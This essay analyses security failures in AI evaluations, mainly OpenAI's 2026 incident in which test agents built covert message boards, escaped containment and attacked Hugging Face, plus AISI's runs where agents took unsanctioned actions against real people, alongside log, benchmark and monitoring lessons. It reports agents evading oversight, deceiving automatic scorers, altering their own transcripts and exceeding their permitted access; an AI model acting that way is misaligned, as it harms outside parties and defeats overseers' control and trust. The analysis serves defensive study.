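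The shared credential was an ordinary lapse in least privilege. The login that let agents fetch packages also let them write files that agents in other runs could read, so they could start leaving notes without exploiting any flaw. Separate credentials that only allowed fetching would probably have prevented the first message board, but they might not have prevented the second. After OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, agents on 8 July found another way to leave notes in the rebuilt service.

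The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. A company can't be expected to have fixed an unknown flaw, but it can plan for one by putting a second, independent barrier behind the first. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then got around them through the package service. Counting OpenAI's barriers would have overstated its protection, because one weak component offered a way past several of them.

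Two decisions by people mattered at least as much as the software flaws. On 27 June the alert worked, and responders found that agents in the test were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI did not stop the run. Stopping it then would have given the company two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. That might have been enough if OpenAI had used the time well, but what it did in July isn't encouraging. It spent about two days closing the routes it knew of and then restarted, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The leaders of incident detection and response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

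The restart is the event in this sequence most relevant to the order of safety practices. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of the environment meant to contain them, but it resumed testing before it had good evidence that the repaired environment would contain similar agents. It got the order wrong within a weekend, despite having plenty of advanced tests and security staff.

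Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. At the company's request, METR and Redwood looked only at 7 to 13 July, as Forlini noted, so their review doesn't cover the sighting in May or the decision on 27 June. OpenAI has little reason to invent missed warnings, so this part of its account is fairly credible, but its explanation of why staff let the run continue is much thinner.

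Weak isolation may also have changed the model. The internal research model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the unintended internet access. OpenAI's later review found that the model's attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over part of its training, and that training sometimes rewarded them. If weak isolation did change the model, closing the gap in July came too late to undo the change. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July.

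Nobody has compared this model with an otherwise identical one trained in a sealed environment, so the causal claim is tentative. An experiment at Anthropic gives it some indirect support. Researchers there trained a version of Claude on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models tested did so. The support is indirect because the flaws in those environments were mostly opportunities to cheat, and weak isolation is only one way to create them.

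In response to the break-in, OpenAI has barred high-risk runs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. These runs must take place inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and it is building tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly. It has also added a monitor that reads the models' reasoning, and it estimates that this monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

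OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, a run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, and it would take little effort to adopt even at a company with modest security.

The case therefore only partly supports the advice to put basics first. Stricter handling of credentials and a proper check before the restart would have helped. But OpenAI had adopted isolation before it ran these tests, and would have earned credit for that on a maturity checklist. The isolation was too weak for the models inside it, and the company responded too slowly when the isolation failed.

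### The AI Security Institute: internet access by choice

AISI ran its test later the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a total of 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' classifiers off. AISI left internet access on because agents needed to download tools and because it wanted the conditions to resemble those of a capable human attacker, who would have an internet connection.

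Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had narrowly failed and that human vigilance had stopped them.

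On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. This response was far better than OpenAI's, although the agents had already been active for three days. The barriers around AISI's own systems were not breached, because no agent tried to break through them.

The institute could have restricted access, because it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted open internet access for earlier models as a reasonable risk, and it said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one unsanctioned action. A weaker model might have taken none in the same set-up, and the decision to allow open access would have looked sensible.

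The timing makes the decision harder to defend. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a hacking test and attacked another company. AISI's first unsanctioned action came four days later. By then Anthropic had paused its own hacking tests, but it didn't publish its findings until 30 July.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, was more sympathetic. He told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he had reservations about the monitoring. Restricting access involves a trade-off, because a model that can't look anything up may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands, and a low score can also produce false assurance. Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely, in a statement reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models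 hacking during testing* (2026).

Testers can still give agents tools without opening the whole internet, either by supplying a fixed set in advance or by allowing connections to a short list of addresses. An agent could get out through any permitted connection, as OpenAI learned from its package service, but a short list leaves testers fewer connections to defend. AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks and adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the exercise. It will also require someone to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

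AISI's incident provides little evidence on whether an organisation should adopt isolation before evaluation, because the institute had both and chose to relax one of them. A fixed order of adoption would not have changed that choice, though a rule that the permission expires whenever a more capable model arrives might have.

### Testing the boundary before the model

How strong the isolation must be depends on how good the model is at hacking, which is what the test is meant to find out. Anthropic likewise says that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. An organisation that waited until its isolation was proven strong enough might never run a test.

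Anthropic's new rules for outside testers offer a solution. They apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and the company says it follows them too. By default, the environment has no internet access beyond the connection to the model, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. Before the real evaluation begins, the testers also ask the model to find weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They do this under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

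Under these rules, testers measure a model's ability to escape the test environment before they measure any other capability. The procedure isn't foolproof. The outer environment may also have flaws, and a model might behave differently when it is told to report an escape than when escaping would help it finish a task. Short trials can easily miss rare failures, which is presumably why Anthropic recommends extended testing when an evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs. But the procedure would very likely have exposed the open connections at Irregular and might have found some of the flaws in OpenAI's package service.

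The rules also require testers to confirm that each task has a solution, which matters for containment as well as test quality. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the model strayed after it could no longer reach its intended target. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. A persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to try to get around the test's restrictions, so broken tests are more dangerous as well as less informative. AISI cautions that this doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, since some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

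Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew a different lesson, telling Scientific American that the incidents had different causes and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Live monitoring would probably have shortened all the incidents, and the three organisations have since added it or begun to. But OpenAI's alert on 27 June shows that a warning achieves little unless someone is ready to stop the test. At Anthropic and Irregular, a working boundary would have left much less for monitoring to detect.

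It is too early to know how well the remedies work, because the organisations adopted them only weeks or months ago and have published no long-term results. Anthropic's search of its recent internal evaluations suggests that the checks are worth the trouble. Anthropic found that no model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but that models had made use of various configuration mistakes. None of these mistakes had led to harm outside the test environment, so nothing had prompted anyone to look for them.

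## Logs as the basis of test results and investigations

Anthropic could search for those mistakes because it had kept its evaluation transcripts. Evaluators also need transcripts when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

### From a run to a published score

A run starts with the task's instructions, a set of tools and a limit on time or tokens. Software that evaluators call a scaffold passes these to the model. The model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, and it repeats this until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. A grader, which may be a set of automatic checks or another AI model, marks the answer as a pass or a fail. The developer then averages the marks over all the tasks and publishes a percentage.

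By that point, a run of perhaps thousands of steps has become a single mark, and very different runs can earn the same one.

| What happened in the run | Mark | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A tool didn't work, or time ran out just before the agent finished | Fail | Too low |
| The model refused, or stopped trying without explanation | Fail | Too low |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | Fail | Too low |
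| The agent found the answer online | Pass | Too high |
| The agent took a shortcut or changed the scoring code | Pass | Too high |

Errors that lower the score cause false assurance in a dangerous-capability test, while errors that raise the score cause it in a test of whether an agent is good enough to serve customers.

Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of all these errors by reading hundreds of logs and other evaluators' reports. Agents in hacking tests found the secret text in blog posts about the challenge. Coding agents looked up the future state of a project in its version history. Agents that were supposed to reproduce a scientific figure by running code read the result from a text file instead. Grading errors were sometimes large. A scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and CORE-Bench underestimated a newer Claude model by 17%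 because it accepted too narrow a range of answers.

Kirgis and colleagues sort these problems by the conclusion each one undermines. Problems of internal validity make the score an unreliable measure of the model's ability, and every row of the table is an example. Problems of external validity arise when the ability is real but doesn't carry over to practical use. For example, project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass a well-known coding benchmark. The last group concerns safety, where an agent may get the right answer in an unacceptable way. In one test, OpenAI's o3 looked for a leaked solution but didn't find one, and the result did not show that it had looked.

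Several of these examples come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that runs many agents through common software and keeps the logs. Its researchers found web-browsing agents that went to the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, and customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. They also found that small gains in efficiency could produce large gains in accuracy, because the time limit had been cutting slower agents off. A benchmark that records only passes and fails would count a wrong refund or charge as one failed task, the same as a harmless misunderstanding, even though it would matter much more to a company.

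Testers can find some of these faults without a transcript, by checking that the tools load before the run and searching the web for leaked answers. Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that evaluators should build better benchmarks, but doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Their argument is strongest for refusals and deliberate underperformance, because even a perfectly built test can record either one as inability.

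### The airline test

The largest error that Kirgis and colleagues measured themselves was in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. The agent under test has to talk to an airline customer played by an AI model, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow a written policy.

Evaluators usually report pass∧5, which estimates the share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5), the number of ways to choose five successes divided by the number of ways to choose any five attempts. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task scores only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

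Kirgis and colleagues examined the runs of 13 models. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, because that pattern suggests a faulty task. After reading the logs from those tasks, they wrote a rubric and gave AI judges the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the mark the agent had received. The judges decided whether the answer deserved to pass, and the researchers then checked each question by hand.

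Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the official answer was inconsistent with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving out all 25 raised the average pass∧5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score was 48% below the corrected one, a gap that Kirgis and colleagues describe as the benchmark under-eliciting performance, or drawing out less than the agents could do, by nearly 50%. The two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

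The judgement that the tasks were faulty depends on the check by hand. The rise in the score doesn't show it, because leaving out any 25 tasks that agents usually fail would also raise the average. Another team, Cuadron and colleagues, had found many of the same faults in 2025, which gives the judgement some support. Someone reading carefully could probably have found some of the contradictions between the policy and the official answers without the logs, but the logs helped the researchers decide where to look.

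They also used the logs to measure how often an agent gave in when the simulated customer pressed it to break the airline's policy, which pass∧5 leaves out. The customer does this in 13 of the sound tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on pass∧5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, a difference that an airline choosing between them by score alone would have missed.

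### How good were OpenAI's records?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research had to reconstruct several days of activity from OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those records in unusual detail, so it can be used to assess how well a leading developer's logs support an outside investigation.

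Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers and read transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They couldn't collect data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

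| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned about the records |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | They didn't know how complete the set was and could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | The set covered only a minority of the relevant activity; OpenAI later put it at roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set covered a bit over 90% of the activity; agents had altered parts of some transcripts |

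OpenAI had selected the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the final set, it used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. To test completeness, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more. They could run this check only because they had two separate records of the same events.

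The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, though it retrieved exact ones for 20 actions. METR estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and used those 20 to check the method. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because containers had reset and wiped recent history, and some probably ended too early.

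In a small share of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of their own actions, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Every alteration that the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but METR could not rule out skilful ones, which would be harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it, so agents could have rewritten the messages before they were copied. METR thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out.

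These limits had little effect on the main findings. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, and a missing tenth of the activity could hardly overturn that. The limits had more effect on claims about the order of events. For instance, METR couldn't tell whether three agents had made a particular discovery before the agent that spread it or whether the estimated times were wrong. It also doesn't know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

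The reassuring conclusions are the weakest. METR found only rare and faint signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people, but said that its searches could not rule out clearer cases. In an invented example, agents do something alarming on three unrelated occasions. An investigator who sees a random 30% of the activity has a 34% chance of missing all three, while one who sees 90% has a 0.1% chance. Real gaps aren't random, though. METR saw weak evidence that agents' own tampering led to some of the resets. If it did, the missing tenth may include more than its share of the worst behaviour.

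Reading the records was also difficult. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and made an agent's plainly deceptive act sound innocent. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can read transcripts competently even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one specific behaviour is an easier task. That may be true of narrow questions like those in the airline study. METR's experience suggests that it is less true of an open-ended investigation, although METR also says that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

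### What developers and deployers should keep

Investigators can use only the records that someone decided to keep before the incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) work backwards from the possible causes of an incident to determine what developers and deployers should retain. They borrow this approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a company's habits to a pilot's mistake.

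One proposed framework divides the causes of AI agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. One incident can involve all three. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the developer may have filtered inputs badly, a web page may have contained malicious text, and the agent may have mistaken that text for an instruction.

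To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and a way for investigators to access it, and information about the tools the agent used. In their example, a customer-service agent usually bases its advice on a customer's past orders, but sometimes a limit on the number of requests stops it from reading them, and it gives generic advice instead. Anyone who saw only the advice might blame the model, but the tool's records would show the refused request.

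Documentation matters because a developer's own choices can cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. To test that explanation, investigators need a record of the changes and preferably the old versions of the model.

Investigators with access to the system can run experiments on it. Anthropic could replay parts of the Mythos 5 run only because it still had the model. METR couldn't do the same with the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. There are obvious safety reasons for locking such a model away, but doing so makes it harder to learn why it behaved as it did.

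### The Exchange Online intrusion

In an earlier case from computer security, one organisation had the right log and most others did not. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. According to the 2024 report of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major incidents, the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

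The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule that raised an alert when a log of accessed mailbox items showed unusual patterns. Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, so a victim with the standard licence could not have written the same rule, however good its staff were. Microsoft later made the log more widely available.

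Missing logs also left the theft of the key unexplained. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed machine's memory. It admitted that it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. Six months later, it corrected its account because it had found no crash dump that contained the key. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key.

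For those six months, customers had a plausible explanation that the company couldn't support. A wrong explanation gives false assurance, because the company may fix the wrong weakness and leave the real one open. The State Department's success in June 2023 depended on both the log and a rule somebody had already written to read it.

### Logs that nobody reads

Logs give no assurance at the time of the events they record unless someone reads them. Anthropic, for example, had the transcripts of its April incidents for about three months while nobody at the company knew about the incidents.

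A log that nobody reads may have stopped working. In November 2025, OpenAI split a piece of its software into smaller services and misconfigured one of them, so the system dropped some of the audit logs it should have published for business customers. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. It found out in February 2026 because customers complained. An alert on log volume is easy to set up and at least helps a company check that entries are still being recorded.

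Unread logs are valuable because people can go back to them once they know what to look for. OpenAI traced the first steps towards the message board to a training run on 8 May. An agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open, so it tried to reach the internet through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Even an attentive reader might have thought little of this in May, but by late July it was the earliest known sign of a serious problem. OpenAI had also saved the compromised service's storage on 5 July, before repairing the service. A team in a hurry can easily skip that step and destroy the evidence during the repair.

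On 1 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI's search through old records had found further cases of agents leaving their test environments. A person familiar with the review said these were limited and there was no evidence of agents leaving OpenAI's network. In September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Reuters) that the company was carrying out a broader review of agent activity. OpenAI said it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. How reassuring that is depends on how much of the record OpenAI had kept and how much it had read, and it has given no figure for either.

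Outsiders had to work from traces the agents left elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes more than 15,000 edits to a volunteer-run programming site in May and June, which nobody noticed until late August. Researchers found the edits in the wiki's history and in public server logs. Other investigators then matched the messages and usernames to those on other websites. Satter and Seetharaman report one count of 18 previously undisclosed sites and another of 23. Sydney Von Arx, whose group made the larger count, warned that all the estimates were incomplete. Researchers who rely on leftover traces can show that something happened, but they have little hope of showing that they have found all of it. With complete transcripts, OpenAI could search everything its agents did.

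What can be discovered later therefore depends on who holds the logs and whether they will share them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to OpenAI in September that it had not released the logs he asked for. A month earlier, State Attorneys General (2026) had asked the company to preserve all records relating to the intrusion. Such a request can protect only records that still exist when it arrives, so how long a company ordinarily keeps its records may matter more than anything it does after the incident.

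### The costs of keeping and reading logs

Storing text is cheap. If each of METR's 1,300 transcripts contained 10 million tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up 52 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick. Recordings of network traffic and copies of whole machines need far more space, and a developer that keeps every version of a large model also pays to store those versions.

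Reading costs much more. METR used $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript, although this also covered analysing the message board. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more tasks, but they think closely reading a small set of logs is usually a better use of the money, because extra runs of a faulty test repeat the same fault. The airline study supports this, since rerunning its 25 faulty tasks would only have measured the wrong score more precisely.

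Privacy is a harder problem because the records most useful to an investigator, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history, can also reveal a great deal about the user. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because companies contribute voluntarily. They suggest that companies retain more than they put in an incident report and give the rest to investigators on request. Kirgis and colleagues similarly propose anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators restricted access, which would also help protect trade secrets and keep test answers out of training data. But with restricted access, everyone else has to trust the evaluator. For example, OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, so readers can check very little of METR's analysis.

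Keeping logs poses much less privacy risk for tests than for products, because the customers in a test are usually invented. A developer that hasn't yet worked out how to handle its users' logs can still keep every test transcript from the start. If an agent in a test reaches real people, though, the transcript may contain their personal data, and deleting it to protect them could also destroy the best evidence of what the agent did to them.

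## Monitoring and its need for inventory, coverage and response

Investigators read most of the logs in these cases after the harm was over. For monitoring to catch a problem while someone can still intervene, four things have to happen. The company has to know that a workload exists and connect it to the monitoring system. A workload is any job on the company's computers, such as a training run, a test or an agent answering customers. The system has to record what the workload does. A detector, which may be a simple rule or another AI model, has to flag the bad event. Then a person or a program has to act in time.

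### The monitoring chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of bad events happen in workloads that the monitoring covers. The records show 90% of those events, the detector flags 95% of the events in the records, and staff respond properly to 80% of the flags. If each step fails independently of the others, the company catches 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 41%, of bad events. Out of 100 bad events, 40 happen where there is no monitoring, 6 leave no usable record, about 3 are missed by the detector, and about 10 are flagged but not handled properly.

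| Improvement to one link | Bad events caught |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Detection from 95% to 99% | 43% |
| Complete records from 90% to 99% | 45% |
| Response from 80% to 95% | 49% |
| Coverage from 60% to 95% | 65% |

The better detector eliminates four-fifths of the detector's own misses but hardly changes the overall share of bad events caught, which would be only 43% even with a perfect detector. A company that tests only its detector will measure 95% and may be falsely assured that it misses one bad event in 20, when it actually misses about 12 in 20.

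Real links don't fail independently, so a lack of alerts is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it seems. In the example, each bad event has a 51% chance of raising an alert. If ten events were independent, the chance of no alert would be less than 0.1%. But if all ten happen in one workload, and there is a 40% chance that the monitoring doesn't cover that workload, the chance of no alert is at least 40%, and further events there can't reduce it below that.

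### Equifax and the expired certificate

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a detector in place when attackers broke in during 2017. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the attackers entered through a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They began taking data on 13 May and continued for about 76 days, sending their commands and the stolen data through encrypted connections that looked like normal traffic.

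Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates a system, to inspect encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks found the problem and renewed the certificate. Once inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses involved and took the website offline the next day.

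The effect of the missing prerequisite is unusually clear in this incident because the device, the staff and the attackers were the same before and after the certificate was renewed. The detector was capable of exposing the attack, but the expired certificate prevented it. A valid certificate might still not have exposed the attack on its first day, because the early traffic may have been less conspicuous.

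The official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach, whereas the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says it went 19 months without renewal. GAO seems to count to the start of the breach and the committee to the date Equifax renewed the certificate, but that explains only about two and a half months of the difference and leaves more than six unexplained.

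Different sources probably explain the rest of the difference. GAO took its figure from Equifax officials and did not independently verify the company's security controls. The committee's Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees who had worked on Equifax's computer systems, so the 19-month figure looks better supported. On either figure, the device inspected no encrypted traffic from the start of the attack until the day Equifax discovered the attack.

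The fault could last so long because the device let through traffic it couldn't inspect, a kind of failure Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. No customer or employee lost a connection, so nobody complained. Blocking the traffic would have brought a complaint almost immediately, but it would also have cut off legitimate users. An alert for a sudden drop in inspected traffic would have revealed the fault with less disruption.

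Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, and the House Oversight Committee found that 79 of them were for monitoring business-critical domains. A list of certificates with their expiry dates is one of the simplest kinds of inventory. An out-of-date mailing list had also helped the attackers get in. In March 2017, a government team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind Equifax's disputes website. GAO found that Equifax forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list left out the people responsible for installing the fix on that website. A scan of the network a week later also failed to find the flaw there.

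Safeguards other than monitoring also failed. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the website's three databases into 48 unrelated ones. Nothing limited how often they could query the databases, and they ran about 9,000 queries. The breach exposed the personal information of about 148 million people. Better access control would have reduced the loss even if the inspection device had never worked.

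Equifax is therefore good evidence for the logical claim, because the detector depended on an up-to-date certificate. It is weaker evidence about the order of adoption, because the certificate was presumably valid when Equifax set up the device and expired later. A company could adopt every practice in the recommended order and still end up in the same position if nobody maintains the early ones.

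### Target and the unanswered alerts

The retailer Target's monitoring detected an intrusion in 2013, but the company failed to stop it. Thieves stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers that November and December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). A kill chain divides an intrusion into the steps an attacker has to complete, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. The committee's staff concluded that Target had missed several of these chances. Target had received automated warnings that someone was installing malware and that the thieves were preparing a route for getting the data out, according to Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014).

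The warnings came early enough to be useful. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes a press account in which Target's FireEye security software raised alerts on 30 November and again on 2 December, when the thieves installed a new version of their malware but had not yet begun sending card data out of the network. Target said its investigators went back to determine what had happened only after the US Department of Justice told the company about the breach in mid-December.

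It is less clear what Target's staff did with the alerts. Doina Chiacu of Reuters reported that Senate staff saw no sign of any response to the malware warnings. But in testimony quoted in the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*, Target executive John Mulligan told the committee that the company's systems had detected and logged some of the intruders' activity and passed it to the security centre, where officials evaluated it. He added that Target was now asking "hard questions regarding the judgments that were made at that time".

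If nobody looked at the alerts, Target needed more people watching. If someone looked at them and decided they didn't matter, extra staff might have made the same decision, and Target needed a better rule for when to act. The second case, which is Mulligan's version, resembles what happened at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when responders traced an alert to its source and let the test continue.

People may understandably dismiss alerts, because most alerts can be false even when the detector is good. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a month, of which ten are dangerous, and its detector flags 95% of the dangerous sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector will raise about 1,000 false alerts and nine or ten real ones, so an employee who dismisses every alert will be right 99% of the time.

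A more sensitive detector can make this worse. Suppose the company adjusts its detector to flag 99% of dangerous sessions, and the share of harmless sessions it flags rises to 0.5%, producing about 5,000 alerts a month. If staff can check only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, they will find about two of the ten dangerous sessions, compared with nine before the change. The adjustment improves detection but weakens response by more. In practice, staff would check the most alarming alerts first, which helps if the detector ranks them well.

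Response isn't one of the six basic practices, so a company could have all six in place and still fail as Target did. The Target case is therefore not a reason to delay buying a detector until every basic practice is mature.

### Which of OpenAI's workloads had a monitor

The Hugging Face incident involved a gap in coverage as well as a poor response. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored some of its models' reasoning, the text that a model writes as it works through a task. But this monitoring focused on employees' use of models for coding, not on research workloads, which included the hacking tests.

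Coverage figures can be misleading. In an earlier account of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, SecurityBrief reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. That figure may well have been accurate for coding, but it did not cover research. In the four-link calculation, coverage means the share of *bad events* that happen in monitored workloads. If a company monitors 99.9% of its coding traffic but 80% of its bad events happen in unmonitored research, its coverage is about 20%. With the other links unchanged, it catches 14% of bad events.

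OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, which supports the case for adopting advanced safeguards early. Basic security couldn't have fixed the unknown flaws that the agents exploited, but a reasoning monitor can detect that an agent is trying to escape even if nobody foresaw the route.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. So two advanced safeguards might have compensated for the failed isolation.

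There are reasons to discount these results. OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what the agents did, so the incident wasn't an independent test of it. The agents were also easier to detect because their reasoning very explicitly described their attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch. Finally, a page is only a warning, and the responders on 27 June also had a warning.

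The same evidence supports the argument for putting the basics first, since the monitor could have helped only where it was switched on. The reason for turning off classifiers in hacking tests doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score unless someone stops the run. OpenAI could have monitored the tests and still measured what it wanted to. It had put its reasoning monitor on coding, but the need was greater in the tests because they ran without the usual protections.

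A monitor also needs access control. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the secrets that agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents might have been able to interfere with the tool, depending on what those credentials allowed. An organisation that relies on monitoring to make up for weak isolation should at least keep the monitor's credentials out of the monitored environment.

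OpenAI's inventory also had a gap. By 23 July, with the whole company working on the response, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI later found another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. It had little traffic, which may be why staff missed it, and OpenAI reported no harm from it. But a company that can overlook a model while searching for every copy could easily overlook one when deciding which workloads to monitor.

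In October 2026, METR reported that there had been gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI said the same month that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This covers the kind of workload in which the July incident happened. But the capability threshold creates another dependency, because someone has to judge how capable a model is to know whether the rule applies. Both models in the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were older than Astra but capable enough to take part. OpenAI had earlier set the broader goal of monitoring all workloads in which a model is connected to tools.

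OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the monitor flags it. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrative access across several clusters, so a response within an hour would probably have been fast enough. But 13 hours is much less than the 76 days that the Equifax attackers spent taking data, and a company that checks alerts only during office hours could miss the whole event. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

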